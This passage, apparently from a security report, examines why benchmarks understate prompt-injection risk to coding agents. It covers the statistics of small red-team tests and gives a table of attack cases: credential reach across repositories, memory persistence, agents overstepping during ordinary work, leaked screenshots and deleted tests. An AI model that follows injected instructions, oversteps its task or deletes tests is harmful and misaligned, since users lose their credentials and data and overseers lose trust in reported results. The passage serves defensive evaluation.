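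A private test is also likely to be small. If the company tries 20 different attacks and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still about 14%. It would need about 300 different attacks, all unsuccessful, to lower the bound to 1%. The test is therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at showing that successful attacks are rare. Willison agrees with Rehberger that unattended agents should run in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials within reach. Those limits don't depend on recognising the attack, though the company still has to check that they work.

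The last column below shows how strong the evidence is that each assumption fails in practice, not how often the failure causes harm.

| Benchmark assumption | Deployed condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks come from a fixed set | Attackers adapt and invent new kinds | Rehberger's three or four successes in five runs; up to 50% success for false data in tests by Choi and colleagues | Strong, but with no estimate of how common such attacks are |
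| The developer makes a standard request | Tasks, wording and instructions vary | 8.6% to 45.5% attack success in CIPR, depending on the task | Strong for the task, weak for the wording |
| The agent sees one repository | One token may open many | GitLost and the GitHub MCP attack | Strong that it can happen, but only in demonstrations |
| Nothing inside is valuable | Agents hold working credentials | Ten of 14 live attacks missed by the best simulation in GitInject | Moderate, from one study |
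| The agent runs with recommended settings | Users loosen settings, and many protections are off by default | Anthropic's usage figures and the HarnessSecurity-Bench survey | Strong |
| Every run starts clean | Files, skills and memory last between runs | Novee's attack on OpenAI's Codex workflow | Moderate, from a few cases |
| Harm comes only from an attacker | Agents overstep during ordinary work | PixelLeak and the tests of overeager agents | Strong |
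| Harm is of a kind the benchmark checks for | Some harm is unforeseen | Screenshots in PixelLeak and deleted tests in RepoGuardBench | Moderate, because nobody can count what all checks miss |
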